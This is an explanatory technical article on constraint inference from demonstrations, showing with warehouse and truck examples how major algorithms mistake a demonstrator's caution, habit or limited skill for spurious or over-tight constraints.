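# Mistaking a demonstrator's limited skill or caution for a constraint

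## What constraint inference is and how it can go wrong

Constraint inference is the task of working out, from records of an agent's behavior, which restrictions the agent was obeying. It is also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning in many papers. The agent, which may be a person or a trained machine, is called the demonstrator, and each recorded run of a task is called a demonstration. Engineers want the inferred restrictions mainly for robots and self-driving cars, which can then pursue their own tasks within the same limits.

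Constraint inference depends on the demonstrator being good at the task. A person who is slow, cautious or badly informed can produce the same demonstrations as a person following a rule. A learner that mistakes one for the other infers constraints that don't exist.

### Decisions with and without constraints

Suppose a warehouse worker carries parcels from the packing tables to the dispatch desk. She can walk through the loading bay in 4 minutes or around it in 6. In the records, she goes around every time.

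To reason about her, the learner needs a model of the job. A state is the situation at a given moment, here the spot where she is standing. An action is something she can do next, such as step to the left. The reward is a number attached to states and actions. Since the job is to arrive quickly, she loses one point per minute. A policy is a way of choosing an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest total reward on average. Together with a description of how actions change the state, these make up a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions earn reward.

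A constrained decision problem adds a cost for doing certain things and a ceiling on how much cost may build up. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that, without a term for randomness in the policy, comes to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

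Here π is the policy, r the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at time t. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. If the ceiling ε is zero, the constraint is hard, as in "No pedestrians in the loading bay". Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that no run breaks the constraint. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and some runs may go over ε as long as the average does not. Constrained reinforcement learning searches for a policy given r, c and ε, while constraint inference searches for c given r and the behavior.

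### Why anyone would learn a constraint instead of writing it down

Some constraints are easy to write down, such as a limit on the torque in a robot's joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, contrast these with constraints a friend already knows, such as not breaking your plates while making toast in your kitchen. You would never think to mention this to a friend. A household robot needs the same restriction, but people find it hard to put into mathematics and easy to forget. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, note that no user can program every restriction that applies across everything a robot might do.

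Other constraints shift with the situation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers choose their speed and following distance according to traffic, weather and social norms. A gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic on a dry road is too short at high speed in the rain. Nobody has a table of the right distances, but they could be inferred from how people drive.

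### The rule of inference

The learner reasons that the demonstrator could have earned more reward and did not, so something prevented it. Chou and colleagues apply this to whole runs: if a better-scoring run satisfies every constraint the learner already knows about, it must break one the learner does not know about. Kim and colleagues want the learned constraint to rule out high-reward options that the expert could have taken but did not. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the same reasoning in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They generate behavior close to each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and train their model to treat it as a violation.

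Constraint inference relies on two premises. The first is that the learner knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, require a known reward and consider this reasonable in much of robotics, where the reward might be the shortest time to the goal. The warehouse learner assumes this reward. The second premise is that the demonstrator gets the best reward the constraints allow, or comes within a stated margin of it.

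Researchers know that the second premise can fail. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that if their demonstrators performed below their best, the method would learn different constraints, under which the poor performance would be optimal. This is not an experimental result, but it follows closely from how the rule works. Because the method assumes that the demonstrator performed well, it can only account for a shortfall by changing the constraint.

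### Six reasons to walk around a loading bay

The warehouse learner sees a 4-minute route, a worker who takes 6, and 2 minutes of missed reward on every trip. It concludes that the bay is off limits. The records fit at least six stories:

- The site has a rule against walking through the bay.
- She can't get through, because there is a ledge that she cannot climb with a parcel in her arms.
- She doesn't know that the bay leads to the dispatch desk.
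- She learned the long way while builders had the bay closed, and has never reconsidered.
- She knows the bay is open to her, but forklifts turn there and she thinks 2 minutes a small price for keeping clear of them.
- She isn't trying to be quick. The long way goes past a window, or past a friend.

Only the first story contains the prohibition that the learner reports. In the last one, the learner has the reward wrong, and the demonstrator missed nothing she wanted. Ignorance and habit can keep her out of the bay without any decision about it. Caution is the awkward case because it responds to a real hazard. But a cautious demonstrator would enter the bay if she had enough to gain, whereas a hard constraint would keep her out regardless.

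Whether a physical inability counts as a constraint depends on how one defines a constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may face a legal speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that cannot accelerate it faster than 4 m/s². The paper treats both limits as constraints. This is sensible for predicting what that car will do, but it causes trouble when someone uses the inferred constraints for another car, because the speed limit applies to every car on the road and the engine limit applies only to the first car.

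### Spurious constraints and over-tight ones

If the site has no rule about the bay and the learner reports one, the constraint is spurious, meaning the demonstrator was not obeying it. A different error occurs when the speed limit is 100 km/h, drivers keep to 90 as a precaution, and the learner infers a limit of 90. Here a speed limit does exist, but the inferred limit is too strict.

The two errors need different checks. Asking the site manager whether there is a rule about the bay will expose the spurious constraint, but asking the highway authority whether there is a speed limit will not expose the over-tight one, because a limit does exist. Someone has to ask what the limit is, and it is easy to stop before that once the authority has confirmed there is one.

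Both errors appear in published tests. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle, and divided the floor into one-foot squares. Their algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares as constrained. People who stay well clear of an obstacle, or who favor one side, will leave open floor unvisited.

Liu, Luo and colleagues ran four algorithms on four small grid maps with known forbidden squares, and in most settings the inferred forbidden region was larger than the true one. The demonstrations came from a program the researchers had trained to respect the true constraint, so human caution did not cause the error. The inference itself can therefore produce constraints that are too tight, and human limitations can tighten them further.

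### What over-restriction costs

The most obvious harm is lost reward. A delivery robot that learns the worker's detour as a rule takes 2 extra minutes on every trip until someone questions the rule.

A constraint that is too strict can also make a task impossible or create a new danger. Liu, Luo and colleagues built a driving simulator from recordings of German highways and tried several limits before choosing the ones for their benchmark. When they capped speed at 35 m/s, the car was already over the limit at the start of many scenarios. When they required gaps of 40 or 60 meters, the simulated car learned to keep its distance by driving off the road, and did so frequently. Sixty meters is the gap that the usual two-second rule gives at the average speed in the recordings. The researchers set these limits by hand, but a learned limit of the same size would have had the same effect, so a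 stricter constraint is not always safer.

The third problem appears when the constraint moves to a new setting. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the shortest path earns 10, the second shortest earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding some point on the shortest path, or by supposing a penalty of a little more than 1, say 1.5, for passing through it. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the prohibition still avoids it. Liu, Xu and colleagues see this firmness as helping a constraint carry over to new environments, and for a real safety rule it does. But if the worker was merely cautious, the penalty was the true description. On a day when the long way takes 20 minutes, she would probably cut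 through the bay, but a robot that had learned a prohibition from her would not.

The same problem arises when constraints inferred from one agent are applied to another. A robot that weighs more than the worker, sees forklifts coming sooner, or can climb the ledge takes on her limits along with whatever rules she was following.

### Why perfect demonstrators do not settle the matter

Even if the worker had no limits and always took the best permitted route, the learner could not be sure what the rule was. The worker's detour shows that something on the 4-minute route is off limits, but that route crosses a doorway, a forklift lane and a ramp, and a ban on any one of them would make her take the longer route.

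Chou and colleagues counted the possible constraints in a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, given four demonstrations of the shortest permitted paths. Any of the 25 squares may be forbidden or not, which gives 2²⁵ possible answers, about 33.5 million. Crossing out every answer that forbids a square the demonstrators used leaves 256. Applying the inference rule that every shorter path must contain a forbidden square leaves 3. Two squares remain in doubt, and either or both may be forbidden. The demonstrations cannot settle which, because no shorter path goes through just one of them.

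Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove a more general ambiguity in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. For an expert driving through a forest, the true constraint is to avoid the trees. Around each tree is a larger set of states from which this car cannot avoid a crash, such as heading for the trunk at speed from two meters away. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. Entering the tube means hitting the tree, and the tree lies inside the tube, so a driver who avoids either one avoids both. The best permitted driving is therefore the same under either prohibition, and safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish them.

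They show that the learner recovers the tube. Its size depends on the brakes and steering of the car in the demonstrations, so the learned constraint reflects that car's limits even when the expert is flawless. The same constraint would be too strict for a nimbler vehicle and too loose for a heavy truck.

Kim and colleagues reply that exact recovery is the wrong goal on realistic problems. They prove that, with enough computation, a learner can find a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe, even when the demonstrator is not optimal. This guarantee is enough for anyone who only wants to match the demonstrator, but it is less useful in the warehouse, where a robot that takes 6 minutes fully satisfies it.

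### The smallest set that explains the data

Many sets of constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so the field needs a convention for choosing one. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do, because each option removed makes the observed behavior look more likely.

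Constraint inference methods usually seek the smallest constraint set that explains the demonstrations. Liu, Luo and colleagues state this as the general goal of the field. Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which the agent's path is consistent with blocking the top, middle or bottom row. Only a blocked middle row explains why the agent took extra steps, so the learner should keep only that constraint. Scobee and Sastry apply this idea by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stopping when the next adds little.

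Chou and colleagues' stricter alternative marks a square as forbidden only if it is forbidden in every remaining answer. In their 5-by-5 grid, this leaves both doubtful squares open, although at least one of them is certainly forbidden. The smallest-set convention does no better there, because two answers tie for smallest.

In practice the convention helps only modestly. Two of the four algorithms that produced oversized regions in the grid tests already had an objective term to keep the region small, and Liu, Luo and colleagues judged that the term had limited effect.

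It also doesn't account for a demonstrator's own limits. If the learner assumes the worker minimizes time perfectly, an empty constraint set cannot explain a 6-minute walk, and the smallest set that explains it still blocks the way through the bay. Likewise, if going faster always earns the drivers more reward, the learner can explain why they stayed at 90 only by forbidding every higher speed, including those between 90 and 100 kilometers per hour, which the law allows.

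## How the main algorithms turn missed reward into a prohibition

Demonstrations contain no forbidden behavior, because the demonstrator avoided it. A constraint inference algorithm therefore has to generate its own examples of forbidden behavior, and it uses behavior that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did. Four families of algorithm do this in different ways. Each mistakes slowness, habit or caution for a constraint at a different step, so a flaw in the demonstrations that misleads one algorithm may not affect another.

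### Sampling cheaper runs

In their 2018 method, Chou and colleagues work with cost instead of reward, so lower is better. From a demonstration ξ* they define a set of runs:

$$\mathcal{T}(\xi^*)=\{\xi \;:\; c(\xi)<c(\xi^*)\ \text{and}\ \xi\ \text{meets every known constraint}\}$$

The known constraints are the start and goal, how the vehicle or body moves, and the limits on its controls. The method marks every run in this set as unsafe.

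The set usually holds too many runs to list, so the algorithm samples it with a procedure called hit-and-run. Starting from one run in the set, it picks a random direction, changes the run by a random amount in that direction without leaving the set, and repeats. Over many repetitions the samples spread evenly across the set.

The algorithm then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z an unknown O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, which is a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions, looks for values such that

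$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{sampled run}} O(z)\ge 1 .$$

All the cells the demonstrator entered are allowed, and every run that earns more reward than the demonstration contains at least one forbidden cell. A long sampled run gives little information about which cell is forbidden, since it could be any of the new ones. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample short variations that change the demonstration at only one point. Each of these enters only one new cell, so the program has to forbid that cell.

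Suppose the warehouse worker crosses an open floor marked out in squares and can step to any of the eight neighboring squares. She wants to get two squares east. Her parcel is wide and she swings a little, so she steps diagonally out and diagonally back. Her path is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 squares long, and the straight one would be 2. The straight path enters only one square that she did not touch, so the program forbids that square. Every solution forbids it, so the stricter convention of forbidding a square only if every remaining solution does gives the same result.

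The mistake happens when the method defines the set of unsafe runs. The set includes every run the vehicle could complete at lower cost than the demonstration, even if the driver could not. If the model allows faster steering than a human can manage, every lower-cost run that needs that steering counts as unsafe. When cost is path length, straight stretches provide no information because no shorter run exists. On open floor, the method learns only from bends in the path, which may be detours around an obstacle or wobbles.

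Chou and colleagues ran into this problem when they recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They still treated runs with less than 90 percent of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, but between 90 and 100 percent they lowered that probability linearly to zero. The recovered map had the largest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because some runs would be mislabeled.

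The paper also gives a guarantee for this test that the cells the method reports as certainly unsafe lie within a padded version of the real obstacle. But the padding is as wide as the furthest the car can move during the longest demonstration, which lasted up to 19.1 seconds, so the guarantee excludes very little.

### Removing the behavior the model expected

Scobee and Sastry start from a prediction of how often the demonstrator would choose each run. A run ξ with reward R(ξ) has probability

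$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{if the constraint set } C \text{ allows } \xi,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Z(C) is the sum of e^{βR} over all runs that C allows, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors higher reward.

The learner picks the constraint set C that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. For N independent demonstrations, the probability is the product of their N numerators divided by Z(C) to the power N. As long as C allows every demonstration, the numerators don't depend on C, so a smaller Z(C) gives a better fit. Forbidding a run removes its term from Z(C), so the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability from the nominal model without forbidding any demonstration.

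In the warehouse, the route through the bay has a reward of −4 and the detour around it has −6. With β equal to 1, the nominal model gives the bay route a probability of 0.88 and the detour 0.12. The chance of seeing ten detours in a row is then about 6 in 10 billion. If the learner forbids the bay, the chance is 1. Scobee and Sastry also assume that all constraint sets are equally likely before seeing the data, so the calculation ignores how common such rules are.

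Now suppose both routes take 6 minutes, so a worker who always takes the same one misses no reward. The model gives each route a probability of one half, so the probability of ten identical trips is 1 in 1,024. Forbidding the other route raises that probability to 1. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints once the improvement in fit falls to 0.1 or less on their scale, and here it is 0.69. The method would therefore infer that the other route is forbidden, even though the worker is only following a habit.

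These algorithms produce the false label because they treat each run as an independent random draw. A person who has found a satisfactory route takes it again the next morning instead of choosing at random. The parameter β can account for many random mistakes, but not for a demonstrator who makes the same choice every time for reasons outside the reward.

Scobee and Sastry drop β from their notation and assume that the reward's scale captures its role, so the model's predictions depend on the reward's units. If the engineer enters the warehouse reward for the same worker in seconds instead of minutes, the difference between the routes grows from 2 to 120, and the model's probability for a single detour drops from 12 percent to about 1 in 10⁵².

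One strong safeguard is that the method never forbids anything that appears in a demonstration, so a single recorded trip through the bay is enough to stop it from forbidding the bay. Scobee and Sastry present this as a weakness, because the method will also miss a real rule if the demonstrations include even one violation of it.

As a further precaution in their test with walking volunteers, they took the nominal reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Some ordinary walking habits were therefore already part of the reward and could not show up as constraints, but the test still produced three spurious squares.

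### Training a classifier against the learner's own behavior

A robot with a hundred continuous measurements has too many possible states to check one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ, which gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean allowed.

Training alternates between two jobs. A reinforcement learner finds the behavior that earns the most reward while staying out of whatever ζ currently rates as forbidden. Then the algorithm adjusts ζ by comparing N demonstrations τ with M of the learner's own runs τ̂, following the gradient

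$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j).$$

The demonstrations raise the ratings, and the learner's runs lower them. If ζ were a table with one entry per state and action, the logarithm of each entry would change in proportion to how often the demonstrators took that action in that state minus how often the learner did.

The subtraction causes the false label because it lowers a state's rating whenever the learner visits that state more often than the demonstrators do, whatever the reason. Unlike in Scobee and Sastry's method, a few visits by demonstrators don't rule out a constraint on a state. If careful drivers spend 2 percent of their time above 90 km/h and the reward-seeking learner spends 60 percent, the update lowers the rating of those speeds even though the drivers sometimes drove that fast.

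The paper introduces the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The expert takes the longer bridge, which looks suboptimal under the stated reward, and the learner concludes that it should avoid the shorter bridge. This protects the learner from the lion, but the gradient would be identical if there were no lion and the expert had never noticed the shorter bridge.

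Missed reward in this family also depends on the learner's skill. In one of the paper's tests, an agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. The demonstrator goes around the track as intended. The unconstrained learner earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The method taught the learner to stop doing this, which was what the designers wanted. But a better reinforcement learner will find more ways to beat the demonstrator, and the method will infer a prohibition against each of them, including legitimate shortcuts that she failed to spot.

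Anwar and colleagues also show how an over-tight constraint can go unnoticed. They compared their method with an adaptation of a known imitation-learning algorithm, and the two did equally well on the original robot, a simulated four-legged walker. They then transferred the learned constraints to a different robot and to the same walker with two legs disabled. The adapted algorithm produced no violations there, but it earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints. The researchers concluded that it had forbidden too many states and actions. Their own method passed this test, with simulated experts as the demonstrators.

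*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* extends these algorithms to constraints that must hold only on average. Each round finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection. It then changes the cost function to raise the lowest cost in the collection as far as possible while keeping the demonstrator's average cost under a fixed ceiling. This pushes the other policies over the ceiling one after another. The paper proves that the process ends at the demonstrator's behavior if no other policy earns the same reward.

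The paper's hypothesis is that, given suboptimal demonstrators, the method would find constraints under which their performance is optimal. Such a constraint always exists if the learner can choose any cost function. If the cost of each action equals its reward, suitably scaled, and the limit is the demonstrator's own average, then every policy that earns more than she did breaks the constraint. She is therefore optimal however badly she performed. An actual run would probably find something that looks more like a rule, but the objective does not favor a real rule over this constraint.

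The practical version of the method is less extreme. It uses a separate network to estimate how typical each state and action is of the demonstrator, and it gives little weight to behavior that looks typical. The paper does this to speed up training, but the weighting probably also keeps the method from prohibiting slight improvements on the demonstrator's small wobbles, because those look typical too. It would not keep the method from prohibiting the bay, which she never entered.

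### Reading a limit off the slope of the cost

The methods so far compare the demonstration with other complete runs, while a fourth family considers only small changes to it. Because people are often far from the best possible performance, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) requires only that the demonstration be locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it.

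The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this in equations. If moving in some direction would have lowered the cost and the demonstrator didn't move that way, a constraint must balance the incentive to do so. A number called a multiplier, λ, measures how strongly the constraint opposes that move.

Take a driver who reverses a truck toward a loading dock. The best stopping point is 10 meters back, and the cost of stopping at x is (x−10)². The driver is cautious and stops at 7. The learner assumes that there may be an unknown limit of the form x ≤ θ, and looks for values of θ and λ that satisfy four conditions:

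- The demonstration respects the limit, so 7 ≤ θ.
- The multiplier is not negative, so λ ≥ 0.
- A limit pushes back only if the demonstrator is touching it, so λ(7−θ) = 0.
- The slope of the cost and the push of the limit cancel, so 2(7−10) + λ = 0.

The last condition, stationarity, gives λ = 6. Since λ is not zero, the third condition requires θ = 7. The method therefore outputs the constraint that the truck may not go past 7 meters.

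The stationarity condition turns the driver's caution into a prohibition. If the driver stops at 7 meters, the cost still has a slope of −6, and only a constraint can cancel it because the equation has no term for caution. If the driver stops at 9.9 meters, the learner infers a limit of 9.9 meters with a multiplier of 0.2. The slope is zero, and no constraint is needed, only if the driver stops at exactly 10 meters.

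Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. Suppose the driver stops at 7 on Monday and at 8 on Tuesday. A limit of 7 would rule out Tuesday's stop, and a limit of 8 can't explain Monday's. For such cases, Chou and colleagues let the last two conditions fail and minimize the total violation. This sets the limit at the driver's farthest stop, here 8, and leaves a violation of 6, a sign that the limit doesn't account for Monday's stop. But if the driver stops at 7 every day, the method still sets the limit at 7 and leaves no violation.

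If the demonstrations are locally optimal, everything the 2020 paper's method reports as certainly forbidden is provably forbidden. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is hard to recover with worse demonstrations, because nobody knows in general how a given excess cost translates into a violation of the KKT conditions. In practice, the reported regions still tended to stay inside the true ones.

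One of its tests used five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a seven-jointed robot arm serving drinks. The researchers required the arm to stay out of a box around the customer, since people can find large sweeping movements aggressive. In recordings of a real bartender, a wide arc around the customer could come from politeness or a stiff shoulder, and a box constraint would satisfy the KKT conditions in either case.

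Because the method assumes only local optimality, it infers no constraint from some lapses. Suppose a shorter route runs through the loading bay, but walls that the learner knows about separate the bay from the worker's corridor, and the way in is a door. No small change shortens her corridor walk, so the slopes balance and the method infers nothing about the bay. The 2018 method compares her walk with every shorter one, so it forbids something on the route through the bay.

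In the 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues prove in general that whatever a learner can establish as forbidden by assuming local optimality, it can also establish by assuming global optimality, if it samples every run that scores better than the demonstration. They present this as a limit on what their method can learn. The limit is also a protection when the demonstrator's skill is in doubt, because the extra conclusions that global optimality allows all depend on her having found the best route overall.

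### Counterfactual KKT

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues introduced Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which combines the balance conditions with generated alternatives and needs only safe demonstrations. It first uses the demonstrations to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A second network, ĉ, then learns the constraint, with positive values meaning forbidden.

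The algorithm generates alternatives from short windows of the demonstrations. It adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions, then uses the predictive model to work out where the altered and unaltered actions would lead from the same starting point. It scores each version by its total reward over the window plus an estimate of the reward still to come. If an altered version scores higher, the algorithm keeps it as an example of infeasible behavior and trains ĉ until ĉ's average over the window exceeds a positive margin.

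A lemma justifies this step by assuming that the demonstrator's run was the best one permitted. Suppose an altered window earned more than hers and broke no constraint. Following it and then continuing in the best permitted way would give a permitted run better than hers, which contradicts the assumption. The altered window must therefore break a constraint. If her run was not the best one permitted, the altered window may break no constraint and just be better driving.

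For the cautious truck driver, a change from 7 to 7.2 meters lowers the cost from 9 to 7.84, so the algorithm keeps it and trains the network to forbid it. A change to 6.8 raises the cost, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm sets no minimum gain for keeping a change. The label also applies to more steps than the lemma supports, since the lemma shows a violation in at least one step and the training raises the average over all of them. Zhang and colleagues defend this with a check in which a large share of the states in the selected windows really were infeasible.

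One term in the training objective can tighten the learned constraint further. It discourages ratings that place the demonstrations far inside the permitted region, which draws the boundary toward them even when the demonstrator was working well short of the limit.

Zhang and colleagues say that the lemma's assumptions are sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly in practice. The list of limitations in their conclusion covers the known reward, the tuning of the objective, the links between time steps that their version leaves out, and errors in the predictive model, but it does not include a demonstrator's limited skill.

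One of their results suggests that imperfect demonstrations can make a recovered constraint too strict. In a simpler variant that uses the KKT conditions to recover a single number, a simulated walking robot was not allowed to go below −3.0 on one axis. The method recovered a limit of −2.05, which wrongly forbids the positions between −3.0 and −2.05. The recovered numbers for three other robots were exact or close. Zhang and colleagues connect the error to the walking robot's demonstrations, which fit the KKT conditions less well than those of the other robots.

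In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden regions the neural version recovered and the true ones averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.43 for the strongest earlier method. These scores don't show whether the method forbids too much, because the researchers made the methods comparable by marking the 15 percent of grid points with the highest learned values as forbidden. That fixed the size of every recovered region in advance, so the scores measure only where a method placed the region.

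### How large a lapse each family needs

The warehouse worker and the truck driver test the algorithms differently. She takes a good route but misses a better one elsewhere, while he could improve his short stop by moving a few centimeters.

| Method | The worker always takes the 6-minute corridor, though a door leads to a 4-minute way | The driver always stops at 7 meters, though 10 is best |
|---|---|---|
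| Sampled cheaper runs | Forbids at least one cell on the way through the bay | Forbids every stop between 7 and 13 meters |
| Noisy choice | Forbids something on the way through the bay | Sets the limit at 7 meters |
| Classifier | Forbids the bay once the learner has found the way through | Lowers the rating of stops that the learner makes more often than the driver |
| KKT conditions | Infers nothing about the bay | Sets the limit at 7 meters |
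| CF-KKT | Probably infers nothing, since small changes don't lead through the door | Forbids stops just past 7 meters |

The method that samples better-scoring runs infers a prohibition from any shortfall in the demonstration, however small, unless the user sets a suboptimality margin. The worker's walk takes 50 percent longer than the best one, so the margin would have to be at least 50 percent to keep the method from forbidding the bay. In the driver's case, the method forbids stops up to 13 meters because every point between 7 and 13 meters scores better than his.

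The noisy-choice method can infer a prohibition even without a lapse by the demonstrator, as the two equal routes showed. If the candidate constraints all have the form x ≤ θ, the driver's best-fitting limit is 7 for every β above zero, because a lower limit would rule out the demonstration and a higher one would leave probability on stops he never made. β only changes how much better a limit of 7 fits than no limit.

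For the classifier, the lapse has to be large enough for a reinforcement learner to find the better behavior and for the network to tell that behavior apart from the demonstrations. The required size changes with the learner's training.

Even a small local imperfection violates the KKT conditions, but a detour of any size satisfies them if it is locally optimal. CF-KKT responds to any predicted gain in reward, so an error in its predictive model can produce a false label even when the demonstrator made no mistake. With more noise or longer windows, its altered runs reach further from the demonstration, and it starts to pick up the kind of lapse that sampling whole runs would find.

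## Establishing what the demonstrator wanted, knew and could do

None of these algorithms checks whether the demonstrator was good at the task. Before anyone runs one on the warehouse worker's records, someone should find out what she wanted, what she knew and what she could do. Nobody can learn this from the records alone, however many there are.

### Why the records fit opposite explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a learner that tries to work out what a person wants from what she does. They model the person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because one can always choose a planner that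 produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives.

Constraint inference takes the reward as known, which seems to remove the problem, but the same trick works on constraints. Let R be the known reward, π the observed policy and C a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and let a planner p take both R and C. Two explanations then reproduce the data exactly:

$$p^{*}(R,\,C_\pi)=\pi \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_\pi(R,\,\varnothing)=\pi .$$

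On the left, p* is a perfect planner and C_π forbids every action that the demonstrator did not take. Only one action remains in each state, so the planner has to follow π. On the right, the building has no rules, and p_π is a planner that always walks around the loading bay. Both explanations fit the worker's route equally well, as do many between them, including the true one.

More recordings don't resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even when the learner knows the policy perfectly in every state. Knowing the reward rules out one explanation that concerns them, that the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is very bad at getting it. But it doesn't show how much of the reward she misses is due to rules and how much to her own limited skill or caution.

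Choosing the simplest explanation of a demonstrator's behavior is unlikely to settle what she wanted, knew and could do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running any correct explanation gives the demonstrator's policy, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation "she does this whatever the reward" needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is always close to the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a realistic explanation would be longer, since it has to record which biases a person has and how strong each one is.

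A learner free to choose any planner can always explain the data with no constraints, and it would miss real rules. The convention of choosing the smallest constraint set works only once the planner is fixed, so it can't help choose one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation of behavior can supply. They call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some, since people often agree on who is being irrational. An engineer who infers constraints is in a better position than this suggests, because the theorem only concerns evidence from behavior, and the engineer can also go to the warehouse and look for a ledge.

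An example in their appendix shows how such evidence can help. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently, as if he had it. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his manner that he will win. The call is the same either way, but knowing how she reached it could help show which she wanted. In the warehouse, it would help to know whether the worker has ever considered the bay, and what she thought about when she did.

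Outside information about competence can also make ordinary demonstrations more useful. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the learner infers a reward from several imperfect demonstrators, and someone declares in advance a limit on how far each may fall short of the best possible total reward. The learner discards any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed their limit. One of the paper's error bounds doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough of the task. The bound depends on the declared limits being right, and the learner can't confirm them from the demonstrations.

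### What changes when the reward is known

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort an inferred reward. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks every policy in the same order as the true one. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how actions change the state, or about the discount factor γ (the weight on later rewards), the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they call very large.

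These results are worst cases, and they depend on the learner's freedom to choose among many rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might weaken them. A known reward is the tightest possible restriction, so the theorems prove nothing directly about constraint inference. But when the reward is fixed, the learner can account for any mismatch between its model and the person only by changing the constraint it infers.

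Suppose the route through the bay takes 5.9 minutes and the detour takes 6. The worker overestimates the bay route by 12 seconds, believing it takes 6.1 minutes, so she always goes around. A learner that assumes she knows the true times and plans perfectly will forbid the bay completely, just as it would if the detour took an hour longer. A suboptimality margin would prevent this.

Skalse and Abate also repeat an earlier result that a wrong rationality parameter β does no harm in reward inference. If the learner assumes too large a β, it infers a reward with too small a scale, but the ranking of policies stays the same. When the learner infers constraints with a fixed reward, the scale can't adjust, so too large a β makes a single detour look like near proof of a rule, just as entering the warehouse reward in seconds did.

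### Whether she could have done otherwise

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person had, which the paper calls the choice set. In one example, a shop sells a cheap package of peanuts in dull wrapping and an expensive one with flashy wrapping and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy package and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. If the robot already knew that she wanted cheap peanuts, it would have to conclude that something prohibited her from buying the cheap package.

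A learner that assumes fewer options than the person had can detect the error as soon as she does something its model rules out. Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on some safe behavior at that point. If the learner instead assumes options she never had, her behavior won't reveal the error, because the records show neither the options she lacked nor those she declined.

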